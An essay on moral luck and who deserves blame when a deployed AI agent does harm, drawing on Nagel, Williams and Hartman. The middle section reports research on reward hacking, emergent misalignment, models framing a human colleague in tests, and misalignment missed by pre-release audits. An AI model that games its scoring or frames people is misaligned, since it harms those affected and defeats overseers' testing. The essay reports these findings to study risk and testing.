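# Moral luck and responsibility for harm caused by deployed AI agents

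## What is moral luck, and who might answer for an AI agent's harm?

Moral luck occurs when factors outside a person's control rightly affect how others judge that person morally. The philosophers Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel set out the problem in two essays in the 1970s, and many of their examples concern drivers, painters and politicians. The problem also arises with AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task by acting through software or devices, with little step-by-step direction. An agent might sort a company's files, answer its customers or pay its bills. If it does harm, the people who built it, deployed it or gave it instructions usually did not choose the harmful step, and they may have had no way to predict it. Whether they deserve blame, and how much, depends partly on one's view of moral luck.

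### The control principle

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004, last revised January 2025) starts from the control principle, the principle that people are open to moral judgement only for what is within their control. A corollary is that two people deserve the same moral judgement if they differ only in matters that neither controls.

Both claims look right in simple cases. A woman steps on a stranger's toes, and the stranger is annoyed until learning that somebody pushed her. Two drivers obey every traffic rule, but one of them hits and kills a dog that runs into the road. Few people would think that driver morally worse than the other. "Judgement" needs a narrower meaning here, since one can also assess a person's character, or call an event bad without blaming anyone. Most of the debate is about praise and blame, and nearly all of that is about blame.

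Nagel, in *Moral Luck*, imagines a reckless driver who runs a red light. Whether he hits a pedestrian depends on whether one happens to be crossing. If two drivers run the light at the same speed and with the same inattention, but only one hits and kills a pedestrian, that driver may be charged with manslaughter and will be blamed far more harshly than the other, even though neither controlled where the pedestrian was. Hartman, in *Accepting Moral Luck*, describes the result as a contradiction within common sense, which implies both that the two drivers are equally blameworthy and that they are not.

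Nagel resists the conclusion that the control principle is just a plausible generalisation refuted by counterexamples. He thinks people do not arrive at the principle by generalising from a few clear cases. When someone points out a new way in which a person lacked control, that lack of control also seems to excuse the person, even to those who had never thought of it before. He compares this to scepticism about knowledge, where the ordinary standards for challenging a belief threaten all beliefs once somebody applies them consistently. The comparison doesn't prove that the control principle is true, but it may help explain why rejecting the principle feels like giving something up.

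In this debate, "luck" means only lack of control, which is a slightly odd use of the word. Hartman reports an objection from the philosopher Andrew Latus that nobody controls whether the sun rises, yet nobody would call this morning's sunrise lucky. Hartman answers that the puzzle remains whatever the word ordinarily means, because people are still blamed for things that depend on what they did not control. Luck in this sense also doesn't have to be random. What a program does can be a matter of luck for the shop that runs it, even if the program follows fixed rules at every step.

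### Four kinds of luck

Nagel sorted luck into four kinds, according to what it is that the person fails to control.

Resultant luck is luck in how one's actions turn out. Two would-be murderers fire with the same intention and aim. One kills, while the other misses because the victim trips just as the bullet arrives. The reckless drivers also differ in resultant luck.

Circumstantial luck is luck in the situations and choices one faces. Hartman's example is a pair of corrupt judges, each of whom would freely take a bribe. By chance, only one of them is offered a bribe and takes it. The luck here comes before the act, so the second judge never did anything corrupt on the bench, whereas both drivers drove recklessly.

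Constitutive luck is luck in the traits and dispositions a person has. For example, a father might run from danger instead of saving his child because he is a coward, and his cowardice might come largely from his genes and upbringing. People would blame him for running, and many would also think less of him for being a coward.

Causal luck is luck in how earlier events determine what one does. If the laws of nature and the state of the world before a thief's birth together settled that the thief would steal, it is hard to see how the thief had control over the theft. This is the general problem of free will, and a discussion of AI accidents can set it aside because it threatens blame for every human act equally. Some philosophers also think causal luck is a redundant category because circumstantial and constitutive luck already cover everything in it.

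The other three kinds are harder to keep apart than the list suggests. A defender of the control principle might ignore results and blame the drivers only for what they intended or risked. That removes resultant luck, but circumstances also shape intentions, since the judge who gets no offer never forms the intention to accept one. Judging people by what they would have done instead seems very close to judging their characters, which depend on genes and upbringing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Nagel's conclusion that the area of legitimate moral judgement seems to shrink "to an extensionless point". Many philosophers avoid this conclusion by accepting one kind of moral luck while denying another, but they need a principled reason for the distinction, which has proved difficult to supply.

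### The lorry driver and agent-regret

Williams's essay, which the website Information Philosopher reproduces, instead describes a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Williams observed that the driver will feel differently from any spectator, even one sitting next to him in the cab. A spectator can also regret the child's death, but only the driver can feel what Williams called agent-regret, which here is regret at having killed the child.

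Williams thought that people would rightly try to comfort the driver by telling him that he could not have helped it, but that they would have some doubt about a driver who accepted the comfort too readily. Agent-regret also shows in conduct, since the driver may want to make some recompense to the family, even if it can only be symbolic. To distinguish this from a cooler recognition that somebody ought to cover the loss, Williams imagined an insurance policy whose premiums someone had already paid. If the driver's unease would end on hearing that the insurer had paid, he sees the harm as a cost that can fairly be charged to him, and he does not feel agent-regret.

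Guilt differs from agent-regret. In *The Purity of Agent-Regret*, Wojtowicz ties guilt to fault, so a drunk driver can feel guilty merely for having driven drunk. The careful lorry driver has nothing to regret until the child dies, because the death makes what he did a killing. Wojtowicz rejects the view, held by some philosophers, that agent-regret always contains a suspicion that one was at fault. The example seems to support Wojtowicz, since the driver can be quite sure that he drove safely and still lie awake over what he did.

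Nagel thinks a lorry driver who is entirely without fault is not a case of moral luck, because he will feel terrible but has no reason to reproach himself. If the driver neglected to have his brakes checked and this contributed to the death, he will blame himself for the death. Had no child run out, he would have blamed himself only slightly for the brakes. Nagel suggests that in cases of negligence, blame seems to correspond to the fault multiplied by the seriousness of the outcome. A dreadful outcome can therefore greatly increase the blame for a small fault, but it creates none where there was no fault. Nagel offers this as a description of how people judge, and he admits that it looks absurd if people are to blame only for what they can control. Whether a worse outcome really makes someone more to blame is a separate dispute.

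### What "responsible" can mean

A sentence like "the company is responsible" can mean several things. The weakest is that the company caused the harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect. That person caused the explosion but may not be to blame for it. The lorry driver is causally responsible for the child's death, and software can be causally responsible for a lost file.

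A person is blameworthy if they deserve blame for an act or outcome, usually because of some fault, which need not be intentional. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a study of harm to civilians caused by military teams of people and AI systems, distinguishes recklessness from negligence. A reckless person foresees the harm and does nothing to prevent it, while a negligent person never considers that harm is probable.

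Being answerable for a harm means owing others an account of one's part in it, whether or not one is to blame. The lorry driver plausibly owes the child's parents an honest account of what happened, and saying "it wasn't my fault" and driving off would not be enough. Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty. It can fall on someone who did nothing wrong, as when an employer has to pay for damage an employee caused at work.

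Of these, blameworthiness has the strictest conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces two of them to Aristotle. The control condition requires that the act originate in the person and be up to them, and the knowledge condition requires that the person be aware of what they are doing or bringing about. The encyclopedia's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) finds similar conditions in most modern accounts, which require a causal connection with some control over the outcome, an ability to consider the possible consequences, and freedom to choose.

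Ignorance does not always excuse someone from responsibility for harm. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) gives the example of a driver who causes an accident by running a red light without knowing that the law forbids it. The driver is still responsible because drivers have a duty to know the law. The knowledge condition therefore depends on foreseeability, which is whether a careful person in that position could have expected that kind of harm, even if not the specific incident. For example, the owner of a self-driving car cannot know when or where it will hit someone, but can know that such cars sometimes hit people.

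The control condition is more contentious when machines act by themselves. Some philosophers argue that blame requires control over events after they have begun, so using autonomous systems can leave a responsibility gap, a harm for which someone seems to deserve blame but nobody meets the conditions for it. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* replies with the case of a driver who knows the risk of driving with epilepsy, drives anyway, and injures a cyclist during a seizure. The driver had no control at the moment of the crash but did control the decision to drive. This seems right, but it relies heavily on the driver's knowledge of the risk. A first seizure with no warning would be much closer to the lorry driver's case.

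*Responsible AI and Its Stakeholders* (2020) lists five conditions for blameworthiness (moral agency, causality, knowledge, freedom and wrongdoing) and concludes that an AI system meets only the causality condition. There is also little point in blaming something that blame cannot affect. That could change with future systems, but for now the candidates for blame are people and the organisations they form.

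### Developer, deployer and user

The developer is the organisation that trains the model or builds the agent around it. It controls the training data and methods, the tests before release, the tools the agent can use, and the warnings that come with the product. It does not choose each behaviour that training produces, and it may never see the files a customer has the agent work on.

The deployer is the organisation that puts the agent to work and sets its tasks, permissions and supervision. It decides which folders the agent can open, whether a person must approve deletions, and whether there are backups. It usually has little or no control over how the developer trained the model. The user is the person who gives the agent instructions in a particular case. Users control what they ask for, how clearly they ask, and sometimes whether they check the agent's plan before it acts. A user who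 is an employee may have had no say over the agent's permissions.

One person or company may hold several roles. An AI company that runs its own agent in its own offices is both developer and deployer, and its staff are the users. A sole trader who subscribes to an agent and types the instructions is both deployer and user. Firms can also split the developer's role, with one training the model and another building the agent.

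Decisions made in one role can affect what people in another can know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts the case of the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients over two years in the 1980s and contributed to three deaths. The causes included software errors, poor testing, a bad interface and exaggerated claims of reliability. One operator testified that she had grown used to the machine's cryptic error messages, most of which had nothing to do with patient safety. She tended to ignore them, and so failed to notice when the machine was set to overdose a patient.

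### The two shops

Two hypothetical shops deploy the same agent from the same developer, with the same permissions, the same care and the same arrangement of files. At each shop, an employee asks the agent to delete a folder of old product photographs, and it deletes the wrong folder. At the first shop, that folder was empty, and nobody notices for a week. At the second, it held the only copy of customers' orders, and people who have already paid are left waiting because the shop can no longer tell who ordered what.

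The two shops did, knew and decided the same things, and they differ only in resultant luck. By the corollary of the control principle, they deserve the same blame, even if the second shop's customers feel otherwise.

How much blame the owners deserve depends on how much care they both took. If both shops did everything that anyone could reasonably ask, the owners are in the lorry driver's position, and the second has reason for agent-regret and some explaining to do. If keeping only one copy of the orders was careless, both shops were at fault, and the better comparison is with two drivers who never had their brakes checked, only one of whom met a child on the road. The developer's position is different from either shop's because it made one set of decisions about the agent, and those decisions lie behind both the harmless deletion and the one that lost the orders.

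## Where does chance enter between training an agent and the harm it does?

The two shops differed only in what the deleted folder held, but chance had entered well before that, and some of it was common to both shops. A current AI agent is a language model, a program that produces text, inside software that turns some of that text into actions such as deleting a folder. Chance partly determined both which model the developer ended up with and what that model wrote that day.

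### Chance in training

A training run is one complete execution of a training procedure, and it produces one model. The model's behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that the procedure adjusts little by little. The weights start at random values, and the training examples come in a random order. A number called the random seed fixes both. A developer can choose the seed but can't tell what sort of model it will produce without doing the run, so the choice gives no real control over the result.

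*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports a case in which the random seed used in training greatly affected one behaviour but not another. It describes three runs of the same further training of a large model to reason in Greek, with only the seed changed. All three resulting models reasoned entirely in Greek, but one left out the required answer line 10% of the time and another left it out 41% of the time. Three runs are too few to show how much results usually vary between seeds.

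Developers also train agents by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, an automatic check scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. Suppose a programming task has a loophole in its tests, and the model finds it by chance once in several thousand attempts. If the model finds it early in the run, the attempt earns full marks, and the model becomes more likely to use the trick on that task and similar ones. In another run, the model might find the loophole much later or never. Researchers call exploiting flaws in the scoring "reward hacking".

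Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, studied 325 reinforcement learning runs on programming tasks. They recorded the step at which at least half of a model's attempts were hacks, and found that it varied substantially between runs of the same recipe. They ran each of eight recipes ten times and used five of the runs to predict the median step for the other five. The prediction was off by about 24%. A simulator fitted to ten runs of a smaller model was off by 11%, without using any runs of the recipe being predicted.

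A simulator can beat real training runs because the median of five real runs is partly luck, whereas the simulator can produce a hundred runs of each recipe with little compute. Some of what looks like chance to a developer with five runs is therefore ignorance of the recipe's odds. Developers can also change those odds. Giving the model easy tasks first made hacking worse, and task orders that Deng and colleagues picked with the simulator allowed almost twice as much training before hacking took over. The simulator cannot predict exactly what will happen in the one run that a developer finally carries out.

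A developer can also mistake luck for skill. *Why2Speak* (2026) compares two ways of rewarding a model, using three random seeds for each. The results varied more between seeds than between rewards, and under one of the rewards the measured effect changed sign from seed to seed. A developer who ran each version only once might have credited the reward with a result that came from the seed.

### Chance while the agent works

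*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) traces how chance affects what an agent does. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. An unusual draw may change the wording of a chatbot's answer, but in an agent it may change the folder named in a delete command. If the model gives the right folder a probability of 97% and a similarly named one 3%, about three runs in a hundred will name the wrong folder, and the surrounding software will delete it.

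A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks less likely tokens, and at zero it always picks the most likely one. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that when models were given the same harmful requests repeatedly, their decision whether to refuse changed on 19.4% of requests at a temperature of one, and on 7.8% even at zero. A developer who tests each request only once could easily record a borderline one as safe.

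Even at temperature zero, an agent's output can vary between runs, probably in part because computers round numbers. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains that, with rounding, the order in which numbers are added can slightly change the total. That order can depend on the type of chip and on how many other requests the server is processing in the same batch. When two tokens are nearly tied, a rounding difference can change which one ranks higher, and everything after that token may differ too. Whether an agent names the right folder could therefore depend on how busy the server was.

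Hardware and batch size can noticeably change a model's output even when random sampling is switched off. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes tests across 12 combinations of the two. Accuracy on a mathematics competition varied by up to 9%, and the outputs of models that reason at length diverged on practically every problem within about the first hundred tokens. A different method of calculation can remove this source of chance on a given type of chip, but it makes the main calculations about 20% slower.

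Even if an agent's calculations were identical on every run, chance could still enter through the environment it acts in. Hydari and Iqbal point out that a fixed seed cannot stop a web page or database entry from changing, or a connection from timing out. A shop's agent might ask for a list of folders, get only half of it because the network is slow, and settle for the nearest match. A deployer can make tests repeatable by replaying recorded responses, but the agent will still receive new ones in live use.

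### Underspecification

Developers test models before release, but ordinary tests often miss a training run that went badly. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) explained why in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A problem is underspecified if it has many equally good solutions, as x + y = 10 does. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data, meaning examples that the developer set aside for testing and that are of the same kind as the training examples. These models may have learned different rules, and the differences appear only in situations that the held-out data did not cover.

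Suppose a developer tests a file agent only on folders whose names match their contents. One training run produces a model that relies on folder names, another produces a model that checks the contents, and both get perfect scores. A shop then asks the agent to delete its old photographs, but someone has saved customer orders in a folder called "old photos", and only the first model deletes them.

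D'Amour and colleagues tested for underspecification in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records, and found evidence of it in every application. They trained models that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed, then gave them stress tests, which probe particular behaviours instead of average performance. They contrasted underspecification with the more familiar problem of training data that doesn't match the real world. One skin-cancer model, for instance, relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious patches. Another model trained on the same pictures would probably rely on the marks too, and a developer might discover the problem by looking at the pictures. When a training procedure is underspecified, two runs can produce models with different flaws, and a developer can't tell from the data which flaws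 a given run will produce.

Those models only made predictions. For agents, *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) compares three nearly identical reinforcement learning runs. The agents scored between 20.2% and 21.8% on one group of benchmarks, and between 26.5% and 28.5% on a second group that was less like their training tasks, so their skill hardly depended on the run. A developer who measured only skill would see similar scores whether the training procedure was underspecified or produced the same agent each time. The developer would have to measure unsafe behaviour directly to tell which was true.

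### How much unsafe behaviour varies between seeds

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) tested how safety is affected by fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model for a particular use. They fine-tuned two small models on two harmless question-and-answer datasets, with five random seeds for each combination, and then gave every model 440 unsafe instructions. Fine-tuning made the models substantially more willing to comply in every case, so chance didn't determine the direction of the change, but it partly determined the size. In the most extreme case, a model complied with 73% or 82% of the instructions, depending on the seed.

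Some of a spread like that can come from how answers are sampled. *No Safe Dose* (2026) separates the effects of training and sampling in image generators by pairing five training seeds with five seeds for generating pictures. The training seed explained 6% of the variation in how often the generator produced unsafe pictures when the training data included a few unsafe images, and 55% when it included none. The division between luck in training and luck in use doesn't seem to be fixed, even for one kind of system.

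In emergent misalignment, training on something narrow makes a model behave badly across unrelated subjects. In the best-known case, a model was trained to write insecure code, and its answers to questions unrelated to code then expressed a wish to harm people. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested 12 open models with two random seeds each. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, and counted the model as misaligned if the insecure-code copy did significantly worse on 240 prompts about topics such as deception and violence. Two models were misaligned with both seeds, and three with only one.

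In one of the three split cases, Llama-3.1-70B, the difference between seeds was modest. The gap between the copies was about one point on a ten-point scale with one seed and two points with the other, and only the larger gap was statistically significant. The timing also varied between seeds. For one of the two consistently misaligned models, the last safe point came at step 24 of 40 with one seed and at step 12 with the other. A developer that always stopped at step 20 would have had a safe model from the first seed and might well have had a misaligned one from the second. Checking the model every few steps would have shown the difference, and Schreiber and Goldstein found that stopping early usually avoided the problem with little loss of the skill the developer wanted.

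Reward hacking can lead to emergent misalignment too. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, trained models on programming tasks with loopholes, using two random seeds per model. One of their tests gives the model a reason to frame a human colleague. A small model framed the colleague in 65% of trials with the first seed and 39% with the second, and a larger one in 25% and 15%. In a variant where the instructions also described the loopholes, the small model's rates were 44% and 71%. The first seed now gave the better-behaved model, so a developer could not rely on results from one setup to choose a seed for another.

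Chance matters less in some other experiments. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained a model on programming problems with faulty tests that rewarded cheating. Across five runs, the models that learned to cheat had overall misalignment scores between 0.25 and 0.36. In four further runs, the model first read documents that described reward hacking as acceptable, which the researchers hoped would stop the misalignment from spreading, but the scores were between 0.37 and 0.55. The ranges do not overlap, so the decision to use the documents mattered more than the random seed. Runs that never learned to cheat showed no rise in misalignment, which suggests that whether a model happens to find a loophole early in training can affect its behaviour far from programming.

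Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, trained a model on risky financial advice under a range of learning schedules, which set how fast the weights change during training. No schedule produced a model that was clearly better behaved and had learned the task equally well. When Schreiber and Goldstein replaced insecure code with reckless medical advice, all 12 of their models became misaligned, a result a developer could hardly blame on bad luck. The random seed seems to matter most when training pushes a model only weakly towards bad behaviour and small differences, including some in the data, decide the outcome. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found misalignment highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training examples, and warns that some of the reported effect may come from quirks of the data and the tests.

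### Chance and ignorance

Fixing the random seed would not remove all the chance in training. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) did the same training run twice, with the same seed and the same kind of chip, so the runs differed only in small details of computation. The two models were barely more alike in which harmful requests they answered than models trained with different seeds. Blame depends on how much of this anyone could have known or controlled.

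Before a training run, nobody can predict which seed will produce a model that frames its colleagues, and the developer can't remove that chance. Once the run has finished, the model's tendencies are facts that tests can uncover. If the developer releases the model without testing it, the remaining uncertainty about those tendencies is ignorance rather than chance. How much of the result is still luck depends partly on how well testing filters out bad runs. Testing never removes the chance in sampling, however. A thousand trials may show that an agent names the wrong folder 3% of the time, but they can't show which customer will have the wrong folder deleted.

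Tests also have to include the situations in which an agent misbehaves. In a 2026 assessment of cybersecurity incidents, the AI developer Anthropic reported that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment as severe as it later found. It has since added tests for the behaviour, including a hacking exercise with a setup error that leaves no permitted solution. Anthropic could have run such a test earlier, so the omission was due to ignorance rather than chance, although the test is much easier to think of after the incident.

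Testing can also miss rare failures. If an agent does serious harm in one session in a million, 10,000 test sessions have only about a 1% chance of showing it. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than that, a developer would need about three million sessions without a failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that needs fewer tests. The researchers estimated the probability that each test input would produce a bad answer, rather than recording whether it did, and used the ten highest probabilities to forecast the highest one in a much larger set of inputs. When they used 900 inputs to forecast misuse risks for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Such forecasts are rough, but far more useful than a report that 900 tests produced no failures.

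### The arithmetic of scale

Suppose each session independently has a one-in-a-million chance of causing serious harm. The chance of at least one harm in n sessions is then 1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ, which is about 0.1% for a user with 1,000 sessions and about 9.5% for a deployer with 100,000. A developer whose agent runs 100 million sessions should expect about 100 harms, and the chance of having none is negligible.

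If 100,000 users have 1,000 sessions each and about 100 of those users are harmed, each of the 100 can truthfully say that it was very bad luck. The developer can't say that about the total, because if it knew the rate, it could have worked out roughly how many users would be harmed, though not which ones.

In practice, some sessions are riskier than others. Jones and colleagues use a more general formula, in which each input has its own probability of causing a failure, and they note that much of the risk often comes from a few inputs. Imagine that one session in 10,000 involves a certain kind of damaged file, and that the agent does harm in 1% of those sessions and never in any others. The average risk per session is still one in a million, and the developer should still expect about 100 harms. But a user who never handles such files faces no risk, while one who handles them in all 1,000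 sessions is almost certain to be harmed, so that user's bad luck lies mostly in the kind of work they do.

Independence is a stronger assumption, and it is often false because a developer's customers may all be running the same model. Chang and colleagues found that models descended from one initial training run wrongly answer nearly the same requests, while models from separate runs on the same data differ noticeably more. A flaw that came from an unlucky run will therefore be present wherever the model is deployed.

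Suppose the training run has a 1% chance of producing a model that does harm in one session in 10,000, and a 99% chance of producing a harmless one. Before the run, the risk of harm per session is still one in a million.

| | Sessions | Expected harms | Chance of any harm if sessions are independent | Chance of any harm if it depends on one training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
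| Deployer | 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 1% |
| Developer | 100 million | 100 | almost 100% | 1% |

The user's position hardly changes, but the developer now has a 99% chance of no harm and a 1% chance of about 10,000 harms. A large number of sessions no longer evens out the developer's luck, because the outcome depends on a single draw. A clean record over 100 million sessions would be good evidence that this model is safe, but much weaker evidence that the developer's way of training models is safe, since a careless developer could have had the same record.

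Actual agents probably fall between the two columns, with some failures occurring independently in each session and others coming from a shared flaw. Early harms from a shared flaw can also alert the developer to it. If the model mishandles folder names, the first few shops to lose their orders have been unlucky, but the developer learns from their complaints what is wrong while most of the 10,000 harms are still to come.

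## Does a worse outcome make the people behind an agent more to blame?

On Nagel's account, even a terrible outcome creates no blame where there was no fault, so the two shops raise this question only if both owners were at fault. Suppose both owners knew they should back up their orders, kept putting it off, and let the agent delete folders anyway. The agent deleted an empty folder at the first shop and the only copy of 300 customers' orders at the second.

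Most philosophers who have written about such cases think the second owner deserves no more blame than the first. Hartman disagrees in *Moral Luck and the Unfairness of Morality*. He describes the usual position as accepting luck in circumstances and character but rejecting luck in results. This combination is slightly awkward, and much of the argument is about whether anyone can hold it consistently.

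### Equal blame for more things

Michael Zimmerman, a philosopher who rejects nearly all moral luck, separates the scope of responsibility, which is what a person is responsible for, from its degree, which is how much praise or blame the person deserves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with two men who carry out identical plans to cause harm, only one of whom succeeds. The man who succeeds is responsible for more things, but both are responsible to the same degree. By the same reasoning, the second owner is responsible for 300 missing orders and the first for none, but they deserve equal blame because they were equally careless.

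This lets Zimmerman agree with much of what the customers would say. Any of them can correctly hold the second owner responsible for a missing order, but nobody can hold the first owner responsible for one. Someone who accepts resultant luck can reply that being to blame for more things is one way of being more to blame. Zimmerman separates the two because of the control principle, which his opponents doubt.

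Zimmerman also applies the principle well beyond results. Suppose a third owner would have run the agent without backups, as the other two did, but never deployed it because her supplier had a waiting list. She has no careless deployment to be responsible for, but Zimmerman would still count her as blameworthy as the other two because of what she would freely have done. He reaches the same conclusion about a man who does not shoot someone only because he is deaf and never heard the insults that would have provoked him.

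Many people find this hard to accept. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives a counterexample from Nathan Hanna, in which a man has promised his spouse to stop eating at the local McDonald's. He would give in if he drove past it, so he takes another route. An owner who tends to approve requests without reading them, and therefore never lets the agent delete anything, is in much the same position. She would have misused the permission to delete, but it would be odd to blame her as if she had. Zimmerman can answer that we have to weigh everything a person would do in other situations, some of which may count in her favour. That may be right, but no customer could work all of that out.

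David Enoch argues against resultant luck by comparing blame with the assessment of rational choice. When a basketball coach chooses who takes the last shot of a tied game, people can judge her choice by the odds she had at the time, whether or not the ball goes in. If judgements of rationality can ignore the result, moral judgements can too. Enoch adds that people have reason to care about these judgements, because how well someone chose given the odds predicts their future conduct better than a single result does. Somebody choosing between the two shops would learn little from knowing that one folder was empty. The comparison makes a standard that ignores luck seem sensible, but it doesn't prove that people should use only that standard.

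### Causing harm and deserving blame

In *Responsibility Internalism & Responsibility for AI*, Demirtas (2023) argues against resultant luck by challenging its reliance on causation. The owners differ only in what their carelessness caused, so anyone who blames the second owner more must think that causing harm can itself add to blame. Demirtas argues that causation comes in degrees; one of two factories, for example, may contribute more to a river's pollution. Some philosophers hold that, other things being equal, a person's responsibility rises in proportion to their causal contribution. Demirtas tries six ways of measuring that contribution and argues that each gives implausible verdicts.

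Demirtas concludes that moral responsibility depends only on facts internal to the person, such as their awareness and their control over their choices. He also argues that it does not require true beliefs. An owner who neglected backups, believing the orders were at risk, would therefore seem equally to blame if an employee had been copying them every night without her knowledge. Demirtas also infers that nobody is morally responsible for what an AI system does, although people may still owe reparations for it.

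Matthew Talbert makes a related argument about causation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports. In one case, two assassins shoot a victim, and either bullet alone would have killed him. In a second case, the victim is hardier, and it takes both bullets to kill him. Each assassin may contribute more to the death in the first case if causation is a transfer of energy, but more in the second if causation depends on what would have happened without the shot. Talbert observes that switching from one theory to the other would not change how blameworthy the assassins seem. He infers that the size of a person's causal contribution is irrelevant to the degree of blame. Since an outcome could affect blame only through the person's causal connection to it, he thinks the outcome is irrelevant too.

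Harm from an AI agent often has several contributors. The second shop would still have its orders if the owner had backed them up, if the employee had named the folder more precisely, or if the developer had made the agent ask before deleting. If blame for the loss depended on how much each person contributed, the owner would need the correct theory of causation to know how much she deserved, which would be strange. A defender of resultant luck could say that harm adds blame for anyone who contributed to it, however little. But then a trivial contribution to a huge loss would add as much blame as a large one, which also seems wrong.

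Demirtas (2025) defends the usual position in *Drawing a Line*, arguing that other kinds of luck can affect what makes a person responsible, but the results of an action cannot. This fits the shops quite well. An owner's upbringing or a frantic week before Christmas can change what she notices and decides, but the folder's contents did not affect either owner's decisions.

### Why the harm might add blame

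Michael Moore observes that people resent those who cause harm more than those who merely risk it, and feel guiltier when they have caused it themselves. When deciding what to do, they also feel that the consequences affect the moral quality of the choice. Moore thinks the best explanation for these reactions is that people who cause harm really are more blameworthy. The second owner will probably feel guiltier than the first, and Moore's view implies that her greater guilt is justified.

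Moore also doubts that ordinary morality contains the control principle. He argues that when people call a result lucky, they usually mean that it was freakish, not that someone lacked complete control over it. A gunman who hits his target is not lucky in this sense, even though he could not control the wind. Nor is it freakish for a shop with no backups to lose something important when an agent deletes the wrong folder, and if anything, the empty folder was the more surprising result. Moore's opponents can accept this account of the word "luck" and still ask why an empty folder should make the first owner less to blame.

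Michael Otsuka replaces the control principle with a weaker one, on which people are blameworthy only if they had enough control to avoid blame entirely. Both owners had that control, since either could have made a backup. Otsuka thinks that once they had taken the risk, how much they were to blame could depend on the outcome. He distinguishes option luck, which is luck in a gamble that one should have anticipated and could have declined, from brute luck, which is luck in risks that one did not choose to run. The second owner had bad option luck, while the careful lorry driver had bad brute luck and is not to blame. This distinction explains why only careless people are open to extra blame. But a defender of equal blame can still say that a gambler who loses is responsible for a larger loss without being more to blame for gambling.

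Hartman describes three assassins who have made the same plan, to avoid relying on intuitions about reckless drivers, which the two sides dispute from the start. The first assassin has an allergic sneezing fit and can't pull the trigger. The second fires, but a bird flies into the path of the bullet. The third kills her target. Those who reject only resultant luck can accept that the first is less blameworthy than the second, although only her allergy stopped her. Hartman argues that the second and third differ in much the same way, since their mental states are nearly identical, luck separates them, and the worse event depends on a voluntary choice. He concludes by analogy that the third is more blameworthy than the second.

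In the shop example, the waiting list corresponds to the sneezing fit. If the waiting list makes the third owner less blameworthy than the first, then by analogy the empty folder makes the first less blameworthy than the second. The weak point is the assumption that such circumstances reduce blame. According to the encyclopedia, one can reply that the sneezing assassin is just as blameworthy as the one who fired. Circumstances seem to matter more clearly when comparing a Nazi collaborator with a man who would have collaborated if his employer hadn't moved him to Argentina in 1929. But those two men lead very different lives and form different intentions, so the difference between them is much less like a difference in results.

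Hartman does not think the successful assassin is a worse person. Following John Greco, he separates a person's moral record, which covers what they are to blame for, from their moral worth, which depends on what they freely do and would do in other situations. The two owners have the same moral worth. Hartman suspects that people notice this and mistakenly infer that the owners are equally to blame. Some philosophers would deny that this is a mistake, because they think people are blameworthy only in virtue of their character. Hartman opposes that view in *Against the Character Solution to the Problem of Moral Luck*. He and Zimmerman can agree that the second owner is responsible for more and is no worse a person, so they disagree only about how much blame she deserves.

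Anyone who thinks she deserves more blame also has to explain how much more. It is hard to believe that she would be twice as blameworthy if the folder had held 600 orders. Hartman at least limits the extra blame to foreseeable results. The owner could foresee that customers would go without their goods, but not that one of them would fall off a bicycle on the way to complain.

### Whether extra blame would be unfair

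The second owner might object that it is unfair to blame her more because of what one folder happened to contain. Philip Swenson, a philosopher at William & Mary, told the university's news site that people may fail to get what they deserve, but "there shouldn't be unfairness in what you deserve in the first place".

Hartman replies that this objection rules out far more than luck in results. He imagines five women. The first drives home drunk and kills a pedestrian, and the second drives home just as drunk and hits nobody. The third gets into her car drunk, but it won't start. The fourth would have driven drunk too, but she had to work and missed the party. The fifth never drives drunk because a drunk driver killed her father, though she would have without that loss. If fairness forbids luck from affecting blame at all, the five must be equally blameworthy. Hartman thinks that, by this standard,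 people could be responsible only if they had created their own characters out of nothing, so nobody could be responsible for anything.

Someone who blames the second woman more than the fourth already lets luck affect blame, so they need a reason based on fairness to exclude luck in results. Hartman suggests that it is fair enough to blame the second woman for driving drunk if doing so depended at least partly on her free choice and she had a fair opportunity to avoid it. The woman who killed the pedestrian meets both conditions for the death, since she could have planned another way home and a death is a foreseeable result of drunk driving. The owner who lost the orders also meets them for that loss. In one respect, luck in results even seems fairer than luck in circumstances, because people often can't choose which temptations they face, while both owners could have avoided the risk of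 losing orders by making a backup.

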